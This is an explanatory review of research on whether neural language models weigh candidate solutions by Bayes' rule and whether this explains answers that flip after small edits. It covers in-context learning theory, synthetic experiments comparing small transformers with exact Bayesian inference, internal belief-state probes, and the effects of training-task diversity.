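# Whether large neural models choose among competing solutions in a Bayesian way, and whether this explains why small edits flip their answers

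## What it means for a model to choose between solutions in a Bayesian way

A language model is a neural network that continues text, and it is not always clear from a text what kind of continuation fits. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) starts with an old riddle in which a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which needs no trick to explain because Monday is three days after Friday. The researchers built thirty such pairs by collecting riddles from the internet and changing a few words in each to remove the trick while keeping the phrasing and length much the same. Language models often still give trick answers to the altered versions.

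A model can read either version of the cowboy text as a trick question, in which Friday is a horse, or as a plain question about the calendar. These readings are candidate solutions, meaning hypotheses the model could act on for a given input. In other settings, the candidates are tasks (translate the sentence or continue it), rules behind a number sequence, or labels for a picture. An answer flips when an edit to the input changes the model's top answer. One explanation for flips is that large models weigh their candidate solutions according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula in probability theory for revising hypotheses based on evidence. If so, an edit as small as changing one weekday could reverse the answer by moving weight from one candidate to another.

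### Prior, likelihood and the weighted forecast

Language models learn by next-token prediction, which means assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could follow a stretch of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that did follow. The weights stay fixed after training, but the model can still adjust to examples or instructions in its input, which is called in-context learning. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian", then ends with "Marie Curie was". OpenAI's GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, although the prompt contains no description of the task. *The broader spectrum of in-context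 learning* (2024) extends the term to any learned use of earlier observations to predict later ones.

Xie and colleagues explain the behaviour by supposing that a hidden concept lies behind every training document. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out from the text so far which concept is in play, and the examples in a prompt supply clues of the same kind. Bayes' rule combines such clues with what was likely beforehand:

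p(h|x) ∝ p(x|h) p(h)

Here h is a candidate solution and x is the input. The prior, p(h), is the candidate's weight before the input is considered. The likelihood, p(x|h), is how probable the input would be if the candidate were right. Multiplying the two, then rescaling so that the results for all candidates sum to one, gives the posterior, p(h|x).

In the cowboy example, the prior of the trick reading reflects how common riddles are among texts in general. A Friday departure is likely under the trick reading, because the riddle ends that way, and unlikely under the calendar reading, because a consistent story would have the cowboy leave on Monday. A Monday departure is more likely under the calendar reading. But the rest of the wording still resembles a well-known riddle, which is evidence for the trick reading, so the calendar reading may not be the more probable one. According to *Multi-Task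 Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026), the balance between prior and likelihood emerges from training on many tasks, and users cannot control it directly.

To forecast the answer y, a Bayesian averages over the candidates:

p(y|x) = Σ_h p(y|x,h) p(h|x)

A Bayesian predictor averages the candidates' forecasts, weighting each by its posterior probability. This average is called the posterior predictive. Strictly speaking, the predictor does not choose a candidate. If the trick reading has 70% of the posterior probability and the calendar reading has 30%, the calendar reading's forecast still gets 30% of the weight. Something like a choice occurs when the posterior concentrates on one candidate, which is what Xie and colleagues mean by a model "selecting" a concept. It also occurs when a user keeps only the top answer.

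*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) uses a setting small enough to compute by hand. One coin shows a one with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.8, and each sequence of tosses comes from one of the two, picked at random. After a single one, the posterior probability of the 0.8 coin is 0.8, and the forecast for another one is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After two ones, the posterior rises to 16/17 and the forecast to about 0.76. After ten, the forecast is almost 0.8, and it can go no higher because neither coin has a greater probability of showing a one. Under a different prior, in which every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the same ten ones give a forecast of 11/12, or about 0.92.

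### Why prediction training favours this forecast

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, showed why a network might learn to make such forecasts without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. Suppose that the training data come from a mixture of sources. For each sequence, a source h is drawn with probability p(h) and generates the sequence, but the network isn't shown h. The network's penalty for each token is the log loss, −log q(y|x), where q(y|x) is the probability it gave to the actual next token.

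Among the training sequences that begin with context x, the share that came from source h is, by definition, the posterior p(h|x). Of the sequences from h, a fraction p(y|x,h) continue with y. Weighting these fractions by p(h|x) and adding them up over sources gives the overall fraction that continue with y, which is the sum in the formula above. The posterior predictive is therefore the frequency with which y follows x in the pooled data, and the Bayesian weighting comes from how the data are generated.

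It remains to see that log loss rewards matching this frequency. Averaged over the data, the loss of any forecaster q exceeds that of the posterior predictive p by

Σ_x p(x) KL(p(·|x) ‖ q(·|x)),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. In the coin example, a forecaster that saw a single one, settled on the likelier coin and announced 0.8 would pay about 0.058 bits more on average than one that announced 0.68. Each step of training that lowers the average loss therefore brings the network, on average over the training distribution, closer to the posterior predictive. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, give the same derivation for whole sequences.

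One condition for the argument is enough data. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) notes that on a finite training set, the loss is lowest for a model that reproduces the frequencies of that set, provided the model can represent them. A large network could in principle memorise its examples and never approach the forecast for the sources that generated them. Another condition is that some setting of the network's weights must produce the Bayesian forecast, and training must find it. The proof that the Bayesian mixture is the unique best predictor does not show that either condition is met, a gap that *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) acknowledges for networks with memory.

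The most important condition for flips is that test inputs come from the training distribution. The excess loss weights each context by p(x), its frequency in training, so a poor forecast for a context that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to the loss. An altered riddle is such a context, a rare text a word or two away from a very common one. Bayes' rule still gives a definite forecast there, as long as the sources assign the text some probability, but the loss argument no longer gives much reason to expect the network to follow it. The network's forecast then depends on how it generalises. Ortega and colleagues make this point about inputs that never occurred in training, including sequences longer than any in the training data.

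Ordinary prompts already fit this condition poorly. A list of names and nationalities is improbable text, because biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that a language model can still infer the right concept in an idealised setting where each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits words. Their proof assumes that the concept was among those in training, that each example adds more evidence for it than the unnatural transitions between examples remove, and that the language model has fitted the training distribution exactly.

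How far this applies to the largest models is a matter of judgement. Genewein and colleagues expect models to approach the Bayesian ideal as they improve, though they list limited capacity, limited data, imperfect optimisation and unfamiliar inputs as reasons why the largest models may fall short. The loss argument supports their expectation for text like the training text, but much less for rare, edited inputs. Feder and Urbanke raise the more basic worry that if the training data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources, no definite Bayesian predictor exists for the network to imitate. The derivation also does not cover the further training that chat assistants undergo, which rewards whole answers.

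### Three different claims

Researchers mean at least three different things when they call a network Bayesian. The weakest claim is that the network's forecasts match a posterior predictive. Such a network is as-if Bayesian, whatever it computes inside. For the coin with a uniform prior, the posterior predictive probability that the next toss is a one, after k ones in n tosses, is (k+1)/(n+2), which is known as Laplace's rule. A device that counts ones and tosses and applies this rule gives perfect Bayesian forecasts without storing a distribution over biases. Feder and Urbanke describe the general pattern as a summary of the input followed by a map from the summary to a forecast, and they warn that agreement in loss "does not establish posterior computation".

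Other explanations of in-context learning can therefore be true alongside the Bayesian one. *Context-Adaptive Inference*, a July 2026 survey by Yao, Jia and colleagues, describes two. One is that the network has learned a general-purpose learning algorithm. The other attributes in-context learning to induction heads, components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what followed it. Neither needs to conflict with as-if Bayesian outputs. Ortega and colleagues derive Bayesian forecasts from learning to learn, and copying from context could be part of how a network arrives at them.

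A stronger claim is that the network itself represents a posterior, updates it and uses it. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a version in which the network's internal activity encodes a posterior weight for each task it learned in training, and later layers use these weights to combine the tasks' predictions. The paper proves that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can work this way, but the proof doesn't address whether training produces such a network.

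Evidence for the internal claim is easy to misread. Researchers usually train a second, smaller network, called a probe, to recover the posterior from the first network's activity. But the raw input also determines the posterior, so a powerful enough probe could compute it from a layer that merely copied the input. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, call this the readout fallacy. Their test requires more than sufficiency, the condition that the activity contains the posterior. In its strict form, it also requires minimality, which means that the activity has discarded whatever in the input makes no difference to the posterior. They also accept a weaker form, in which the extra detail remains but a simple linear readout can isolate the posterior.

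A model may represent a posterior without using it to choose an answer. In *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, Wu (2026) constructs two systems that hold the same posterior and report it identically after any evidence. Only one uses it to classify inputs, so asking the systems about probabilities can't distinguish them. Observing a model's decisions can't establish what it believes, either. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) points out that many different beliefs can lead to the same best action, and a model can act like a Bayesian without the beliefs that would justify the action. To test whether a model uses a posterior internally, researchers need to change the supposed posterior inside the network and check whether the answer changes as Bayes' rule requires.

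The remaining claim is that training itself chooses between solutions in a Bayesian way. Here the evidence is the training set, and the candidate solutions are whole functions from inputs to outputs, or regions in the space of possible weights. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) makes the claim precise for functions. The prior probability of a function f is the chance that a network with random weights computes f before any training. Its posterior probability is the share of f among the random networks that make no mistakes on the training set. Real networks get their weights from stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small corrections, each based on a small batch of examples. The claim is that this procedure finds f about as often as its posterior probability predicts.

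A related approach, singular learning theory, works with weights directly. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) summarises it. The posterior of a setting of the weights falls exponentially with its loss multiplied by the number of training examples. Probability gathers in separate regions, which the paper calls internal models, and learning amounts to selecting between these regions as the data grow. This theory describes Bayesian learning, so to apply it to an ordinary network, researchers treat the neighbourhood of the trained weights as a small Bayesian model. That is a working assumption, and its value depends on how well it predicts. A set of *Lecture notes* (2026) on the statistical physics of networks explains that the Bayesian treatment assumes training with added random noise, run until the distribution of weights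 stops changing. This treatment does not cover effects of the order of the training data.

Any training method that reaches the minimum of the log loss produces Bayesian outputs, whether or not it samples solutions in proportion to a posterior. Training could also pick functions just as Bayes' rule would and yield an image classifier that weighs no hypotheses when it processes an image. Wu makes the same distinction for language models.

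### What the account has to explain

Flips alone are weak evidence for a Bayesian account, because nearly any theory allows an answer to change when the input does. It is harder to explain answers that flip after an irrelevant edit or stay the same after a relevant one.

Under Bayes' rule, an edit is irrelevant if it changes the likelihood by the same factor under every candidate solution and leaves each candidate's own predictions unchanged. The posterior predictive then stays the same. For example, reordering the tosses of one coin is irrelevant because the tosses are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Yet Yao and colleagues report that the order and format of examples in a prompt can change a language model's output dramatically. A defender of the Bayesian account can answer that format does carry evidence in ordinary text, where a quiz page looks different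 from an exam paper. To keep this effect out of their proof, Xie and colleagues had to assume that no separator between examples is much more probable under one concept than under another.

The altered cowboy riddle is the opposite case, and a defender of the Bayesian account could explain it in three ways. The prior for the trick reading may be too strong for one weekday to overturn, the model may have learned a likelihood in which the weekday hardly matters, or the calendar reading may not be among the model's candidates. Wu stresses that Bayes' rule only redistributes probability over hypotheses fixed beforehand. A hypothesis that starts at zero probability stays there whatever the evidence. Genewein and colleagues conclude that prompting may therefore be unable to get an ideal predictor to perform a task substantially unlike any in its training mixture.

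With this many replies available, the Bayesian account could fit any pattern of answers after the fact. Feder and Urbanke avoid this problem by writing the sources themselves, so they know the prior and the likelihoods before the network makes any forecasts. Nobody can do that for internet text, so researchers have to estimate a language model's prior from evidence other than the flip it is meant to explain, such as the frequency of a phrasing in the training data or the model's answers to other inputs.

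## Small transformers compared with exact Bayesian inference

Researchers can measure how far a network's output is from the exact Bayesian forecast when they designed the process that generates the data. The networks in these experiments are small, mostly with a few million weights, and each learns one artificial task. A close match shows that the architecture and training objective can produce nearly Bayesian forecasts, but not whether they do so on internet text.

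### Inferring a concept from examples

Xie and colleagues supplied both a proof and a synthetic test. In the proof, all the examples in a prompt come from one concept θ*, and the question is whether any other concept θ can keep a share of the posterior. The weight of θ relative to θ* is the ratio of their priors multiplied by exp(n·r), where n is the number of examples and

r = (1/n) log [p(prompt|θ) / p(prompt|θ*)].

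If r settles at a negative value, the weight of θ falls exponentially as examples accumulate. At r = −0.5, ten examples reduce the weight to less than 1% of its starting value.

The unnatural joins between examples threaten this result, because a join may happen to be less improbable under a wrong concept than under the right one. But each join can favour the wrong concept by only a bounded amount, while the tokens inside an example favour the right one on average. Xie and colleagues call θ* distinguishable if, for every other θ,

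Σ_j KL_j(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim.

The left side sums the average difference between the two concepts' predictions over the tokens of one example. The right side bounds how much the example's unusual start and the separator before it can hurt inference. Longer examples increase the left side without changing the right side. When the condition holds, the mismatch with the training data slows convergence but doesn't prevent it, and the top answer approaches the best possible one. When the condition fails for some θ, more examples may not help, but θ's predictions are then close to those of θ*, so using θ adds little error. Under further assumptions, the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k for examples of k tokens.

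Xie and colleagues generated about 10 million tokens from an equal mixture of five concepts, each a hidden Markov model. They trained networks on this text and gave them prompts of up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, transformers with 4, 12 and 16 layers reached 60%, 81% and 85%. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size, reached 96%. A predictor that knew the concept would have scored 100%, because the researchers counted the concept's most likely token as the correct answer.

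The LSTM did better on prompts even though its loss on ordinary held-out text was slightly higher than the two larger transformers' (1.35 against 1.33). Low average loss was therefore weak evidence of good performance on prompts.

In-context learning disappeared when the training text came from a single concept or contained every possible transition at random. It also failed on prompts from five new concepts, as expected if those concepts had zero prior probability. More surprisingly, reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 points. All of these results concern accuracy, and a network could pick the right token even if its probabilities were far from the posterior predictive distribution.

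### Training a network on a chosen prior

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) directly compared a transformer's probabilities with those from exact Bayesian inference. Its training method, based on the loss argument, is to choose a prior over tasks, repeatedly draw a task and a small dataset from it, hide one label, and train a transformer to forecast that label from the rest of the dataset. The trained network can then make a forecast for a new dataset in a single pass. It receives no information about the order of the data points, so reordering them cannot change its forecast.

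The first test used the Gaussian process, a prior over curves for which the posterior predictive has an exact formula. The network's average forecasts and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the match improved with more training. When the smoothness and scale of the curves were also unknown, there was no formula to compare with, but average log loss still ranks methods by how close they are to the posterior predictive. By that measure, the network came closer than two standard approximations, and it ran more than 200 times as fast as either.

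*Universal priors* (2026) reports a similar check for problems in which the prior itself is uncertain. With only two, five or ten possible priors, the researchers could compute the exact Bayesian estimate. The transformer's estimates differed from it very little compared with the exact method's regret, which is the extra error from not knowing the prior.

These tests used data from the same prior as the training data, where the loss argument is strongest. In *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfectly pretrained model performs Bayesian model averaging, meaning that it forecasts with the posterior predictive. For an imperfect model, the average error is at most a term that shrinks as 1/T, where T is the number of examples in the prompt, plus the error left over from pretraining, which adding examples does not reduce. They also prove that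 attention, the part of a transformer that lets each position draw information from earlier ones, can carry out this averaging in a linear model with Gaussian noise, given enough examples.

### Bayesian wind tunnels

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) built four artificial tasks that they call Bayesian wind tunnels. Each sequence follows a new rule, drawn from too many possibilities for a network to memorise. They mainly measured error as the difference in entropy, or uncertainty, between the network's forecast and the exact Bayesian forecast. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. Because different forecasts can have the same entropy, they also compared the full distributions on two of the tasks and found average divergences below 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

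In the matching task, a rule pairs each of 20 inputs with a different output. The network reads some of the pairs and predicts the output for a new input. Every unused output is equally likely, so after twelve pairs exact Bayesian inference gives probability 1/8 to each of the remaining eight, an entropy of three bits. A transformer with 2.67 million weights came within 0.003 bits of the exact entropy on average.

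Ruling out the outputs already used and dividing the probability equally among the rest gives the exact forecast, so the result does not show that the network weighs all of the roughly 2.4 × 10^18 possible pairings. Similarly, a program can apply Laplace's rule by counting ones.

In the second, more demanding task, each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five hidden states, and the network reads that model's probabilities at the start. To forecast exactly, it must keep a probability for each hidden state and revise all five after every symbol. The standard method, the forward algorithm, first updates these probabilities using the chances of changing state. It then multiplies each by the chance that the state would emit the observed symbol, and rescales them to sum to one. At the training length of 20 steps, the best transformer's error was 0.000075 bits. The error rose smoothly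 to about 0.013 bits at 30 steps and 0.029 at 50, which suggests that the network had learned a procedure it could repeat, though not perfectly.

Agarwal and colleagues compared architectures using networks of broadly similar size. Mamba, a recent design, reads the input in sequence and adjusts its memory updates to that input. The feed-forward network received the whole sequence at once and had no attention or running memory. In the recall task, the networks had to give the partner of a cue from a list of arbitrary pairs.

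| Network | Matching, error in bits | Hidden Markov model, error in bits | Recall, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance level |

The transformer's error on the hidden Markov task is 0.049 bits, about 650 times that of the version tuned for the task, although the two have almost the same number of weights. So how closely a transformer matches the exact posterior depends heavily on training choices as well as architecture.

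The LSTM failed here but succeeded in the experiment of Xie and colleagues, which also used hidden Markov models. This is probably because the five concepts in that experiment never changed, so the LSTM could store their transition probabilities in its weights during training. In the wind tunnel, the network has to read new probabilities from each input and apply them. Agarwal and colleagues say that their comparison shows what each design learned under standard training, and that better initialisation might narrow the gaps.

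The researchers then looked inside the transformers. In the matching task, removing any one layer raised the error more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer mattered far more than any other. (A head is one of several attention units that work side by side.) In later layers, attention concentrated on the possibilities not yet ruled out. A transformer trained on the hidden Markov task without attention in its top two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits at 20 steps, but 1.79 bits at 50 steps.

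To see where the updating happens, Agarwal and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the exact posterior's entropy from the activity before each part of a layer, then applied the same probes to the activity after it. The prediction improved most after the feed-forward parts, which process each position separately. They conclude that attention mainly routes information and the feed-forward parts do most of the numerical updating. The removal experiments support the claim that attention is necessary. These separate roles are less certain, because the evidence for them is how well a probe recovers the entropy, a single number that many different posteriors share.

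### Choosing between kinds of rule

Agarwal and colleagues claim exact inference only for eliminating hypotheses and tracking hidden states. An altered riddle poses a different problem, because two kinds of explanation compete for the same input. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tests a simple version of this competition, using rules that pair 16 symbols with one another. Half the rules are rotations, which shift every symbol by the same number of places around a circle, and the rest are arbitrary one-to-one pairings.

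The first pair doesn't help distinguish the two kinds of rule, because some rotation fits any pair. If the second pair fits the same shift, that match was certain under a rotation but had a 1 in 15 chance under an arbitrary pairing. The Bayes factor, which is the ratio of these two likelihoods, is 15, and the posterior probability of a rotation is 94%. A third matching pair multiplies the Bayes factor by 14, to 210, and raises the posterior to 99.5%. If any pair breaks the pattern, the posterior probability of a rotation falls to zero.

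With ordinary numbers as symbols, a transformer with 2.8 million weights learned this well. Its average entropy error was 0.12 bits, compared with 0.008 bits for a network with 25 million weights. When one contradictory pair gave decisive evidence against a nearly certain conclusion, the small network's uncertainty jumped at once. This flip was correct, because the exact posterior changes in the same way.

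The network's error rose to 1.28 bits when Dalal and colleagues renamed the symbols at random in every sequence and supplied the key at the start. Even a network with 316 million weights had an error of 1.17 bits. Renaming does not change which kind of rule is more probable, so the error comes from the network. Arbitrary symbols that kept the same meaning throughout training gave an error of only 0.009 bits, so numerals were not essential. A network trained only to look up symbols learned to do so perfectly, so reading the key was not too hard. But one trained to look up a symbol and then shift it reached just 18.6% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

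The failed network still ruled out outputs that had already been used, so it behaved like Bayesian inference over arbitrary pairings, with no separate hypothesis for rotations. Such inference would miss the correct entropy by about 1.3 bits on average, almost exactly the network's error. Half of the training sequences were rotations, so the prior that best describes a network's outputs can differ sharply from the frequencies in its training data when the evidence for a candidate is hard to compute. Even with ordinary numbers, one network stayed in the same state for about 80,000 training steps before it abruptly began to recognise rotations.

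Results on other kinds of rule show that the obstacle is the computation needed to recognise the rule. An involution swaps symbols in pairs, so if A leads to B, then B leads to A. A network can check this by finding an earlier output that matches the current input, whatever the symbols mean, and its error on involutions was about 0.01 bits whether or not the symbols were renamed. The network also learned to tell involutions from rules that move symbols in cycles of three, with an entropy error of about 0.08 bits. It failed on affine rules, which multiply a number and then add to it, with an error of 1.11 bits, and a network nine times as large did no better. Dalal and colleagues did not try the gradual training schedule that had helped with rotations, so a better schedule might still work.

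### Belief states inside the network

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for the posterior itself. The residual stream is the list of numbers at each position that successive layers read and add to. The researchers trained transformers on text from known hidden Markov models. After each token, an ideal observer holds a belief state, which is a probability for every hidden state. If η is the belief before token x, the belief afterwards is

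η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**),

where T(x) contains the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each hidden state to each other one, and the denominator makes the new beliefs sum to one.

One of these models has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle. The beliefs that different texts can produce form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the last layer's residual stream to the exact beliefs, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

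Another process in the study produces two random bits followed by a third that depends on both. It has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same forecast for the next token. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear fit), but poorly matched distances between next-token forecasts (R² = 0.31). The network had kept distinctions that were unnecessary for predicting the next token but necessary for predicting later ones. This information was spread across several layers, and the last layer alone did not contain it.

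Because the readout is linear, the result comes close to meeting the weaker test that Kalburge and Lengyel accept for an internal posterior. But a regression cannot show that the network uses the belief to make its forecast. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes stricter requirements for a related claim, that a network's activity falls into discrete states. The proposed states must predict transitions in held-out text, and changing one inside the network must have effects specific to that state. The paper uses an untrained transformer as a control because some structure in the activity may come from the input alone.

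Other work examines how a transformer computes these beliefs. The update formula handles one token at a time, whereas attention processes many positions in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) explains intermediate patterns of activity by treating attention as a set of partial Bayesian updates, which later parts of the network combine into the full belief. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), transformers trained on data made of several independent parts learned a separate belief for each part and stored these beliefs in separate directions. When the parts were not independent, the networks at first represented them as independent, which lost information, and corrected this only gradually. A partly trained network may therefore differ systematically from the exact posterior by failing to represent how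 its uncertainties are related.

### When gradient descent gives the same forecast

A rival account holds that transformers run an ordinary learning algorithm on the examples in the prompt. Most of the evidence comes from linear regression, where each output y is a weighted sum of inputs x plus noise. Suppose that the unknown weights w have a Gaussian prior with variance τ² and the noise has variance σ². Up to a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is

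−Σ(y − w·x)²/2σ² − |w|²/2τ².

Maximising this expression is the same as ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty of λ|w|², with λ = σ²/τ². A Gaussian posterior peaks at its mean, so ridge regression also gives the mean of the Bayesian forecast.

With a single weight, the ridge estimate is Σxy/(Σx² + λ). One gradient descent step of size η from zero, on half the squared error, gives ηΣxy. The two are equal when η = 1/(Σx² + λ). A network with a suitable fixed step size would therefore give nearly Bayesian forecasts on typical prompts, but its forecasts would differ more from the Bayesian ones when the inputs were unusually large or small. With more weights, several steps can approximate the ridge estimate, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also makes this connection.

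Transformers can implement either ridge regression or gradient descent. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) constructs transformers that approximate ridge regression and proves that their error is close to the Bayesian minimum. The best-known work on the rival account, gradient descent, is by von Oswald and colleagues (2023). According to Dalal and colleagues, it showed that a layer with a simplified, linear form of attention can perform one step of gradient descent. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives explicit weights for such a layer.

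Experiments on trained networks also leave open which algorithm they use. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) found that their predictions closely matched gradient descent, ridge regression or exact least squares, depending on the network's depth and the noise in the data. As networks became wider and deeper, their predictions converged on the Bayesian ones. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues instead for a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope.

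Some versions of the gradient-descent claim are too general to be an alternative to the Bayesian one. Dherin and colleagues prove that a prompt affects a transformer block in the same way as a change to the block's weights, and that such changes can be written as gradient steps. They point out that the gradient form follows from algebra, since any sequence of additive changes can be written that way for some suitably chosen loss. It holds for any prompt, even in an untrained network.

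Testing the uncertainty of the forecasts as well as their average separates the accounts better. One run of gradient descent produces a single estimate of the weights, whereas a Bayesian forecast also has a spread that depends on the evidence. In the regression wind tunnel of Agarwal and colleagues, the transformer was given six noisy examples and forecast a full distribution for the next output. Its divergence from the exact Bayesian forecast was 0.034 nats, against 0.22 for a feed-forward network of the same size. A network that only estimated the weights would need another mechanism to match that spread, but not necessarily an explicit posterior, because the spread has a simple formula in this setting.

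### Predicting well without recovering the rule

Dalal and colleagues tested commercial language models from 2025 or earlier on the involution task. OpenAI's GPT-4o was correct 21% of the time when it answered directly, but 9% of the time when asked to reason step by step, close to the 6% expected from guessing. Its written reasoning did not identify the swapping pattern, whereas one might expect a model to be able to state the right rule if its forecasts reflect a posterior concentrated on that rule. The comparison used one prompt template and small samples.

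The models' direct forecasts moved in the right direction as evidence accumulated, but their entropy errors ranged from 0.55 to 1.07 bits. The prompt described the rule as a one-to-one pairing but omitted that half of the rules were involutions. Part of the error may therefore come from models starting with a lower prior for involutions than the reference used, rather than from faulty updating.

Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, looked more closely at the rules models state, testing four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Each item had seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and a hidden rule determined its label. A rule might require one attribute to be high and another to be low or medium. The models saw 100 or 200 labelled items, enough that only one rule of the permitted kind fit them all. They then labelled new items directly and, separately, stated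 the rule.

Direct labelling was 67% to 83% accurate. Applying the stated rules to new items was only 50% to 63% accurate, where chance was 50%. No model ever named exactly the right attributes. On average, the models listed about seven, nearly all that were available. On the same items, applying the stated rule reversed 32% to 39% of the labels that the model had got right directly.

The direct answers also fell well short of the Bayesian ideal. The examples left only one permitted rule, so a Bayesian learner that considered only permitted rules would have labelled every new item correctly. The language model's lower accuracy shows that its predictions were far from those of a posterior concentrated on the true rule, which does not by itself mean that it updates incorrectly, because it may also give weight to many other rules.

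Liu and colleagues then trained a smaller model, with 7 billion weights, on one family of rules. Before training, it never recovered a complete rule, and its direct labels were 64% accurate. Training it only to state rules raised recovery to 96% but reduced the accuracy of its direct labels to chance. Training it on both tasks together raised recovery to 97% and labelling accuracy to 98%, and both abilities carried over to other families of rules. So a model can learn to state a rule without being able to use it when labelling directly, and the rule it states is not reliable evidence of how it produces its answers.

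## How training decides which solutions compete and how strongly

The renaming experiment of Dalal and colleagues showed that a network's candidate solutions and their priors depend on more than the frequencies in its training data. Researchers have looked for the other influences by varying how many tasks a network is trained on, how long it trains and how large it is.

### Training on a limited pool of tasks

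Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a set of eight hidden weights, w. The network reads up to 16 examples, each with inputs x and an output y = w·x plus noise, and predicts each output from the examples before it. Before training, the researchers drew a pool of tasks from a Gaussian distribution. Every training sequence used a task from this pool, with fresh inputs and noise.

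Two different priors make sense here, and each gives its own Bayesian predictor. The memorising predictor, as later work calls it, considers only the tasks in the pool. It starts with equal weights on all of them and multiplies each by the likelihood, so the weight of task w_i is proportional to

exp(−Σ(y − w_i·x)² / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Its estimate of w is the weighted average of the tasks in the pool. The generalising predictor takes the whole Gaussian distribution as its prior, which makes it ridge regression.

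An example with a single weight shows how the memorising predictor differs from ridge regression. Suppose the pool contains only the weights 1 and 3, the noise variance is 0.25, and a new task has weight 1.8. If every example has x = 1 and y = 1.8, the memorising predictor estimates 1.34 after one example and 1.02 after three. Ridge regression estimates 1.44 and then 1.66. With more examples, the memorising predictor puts more probability on 1, the nearest weight in its pool, so its estimate moves further from 1.8.

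The memorising predictor has the lowest possible average error on tasks from the pool, so a network that fully minimised its training loss would match it. Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks did match it, and they performed poorly on new tasks. With larger pools, the networks moved towards ridge regression. They did much better on new tasks than the memorising predictor, but their training loss was higher than it could have been.

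Raventós and colleagues then trained on more sequences without enlarging the pool. For pools of 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra training made the forecasts less like ridge regression. For pools of 32,768 or more, it made them more like it, even though the memorising predictor would still have had a lower training loss. A smaller network had the same threshold after four times as much training, so the switch was not simply a result of stopping too early. The transformer also did better than a memorising predictor whose prior blurred each task by the amount that worked best on new tasks, so the networks were not just remembering the tasks imprecisely.

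Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian because it departs from the Bayesian predictor whose prior is the training pool. The network is still as-if Bayesian, because its forecasts match a posterior predictive under a broader prior that covers tasks that never occurred in training. It can also perform tasks outside the training mixture, which Genewein and colleagues thought prompting might not get an ideal predictor to do.

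The network's own properties affect this prior. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the number of tasks at which the switch occurred. In small networks, adding layers or widening the embeddings raised that number. An estimate of the prior based only on a model's training data would miss these effects.

### Several algorithms in one network

A network can follow more than one predictor. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The training pool held between 4 and 2,048 chains, each with ten states.

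Here too, a network can either identify which training chain produced the sequence or estimate the probabilities from the sequence alone. It can also use either the frequencies of single states or those of neighbouring pairs. That makes four possible algorithms. The best one for new chains counts pairs and forecasts that state j will follow state i with probability

(1 + times j has followed i) / (10 + times i has occurred),

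which is Laplace's rule extended to ten outcomes. The best one for training chains weights each stored chain by the product of its probabilities for all the observed transitions.

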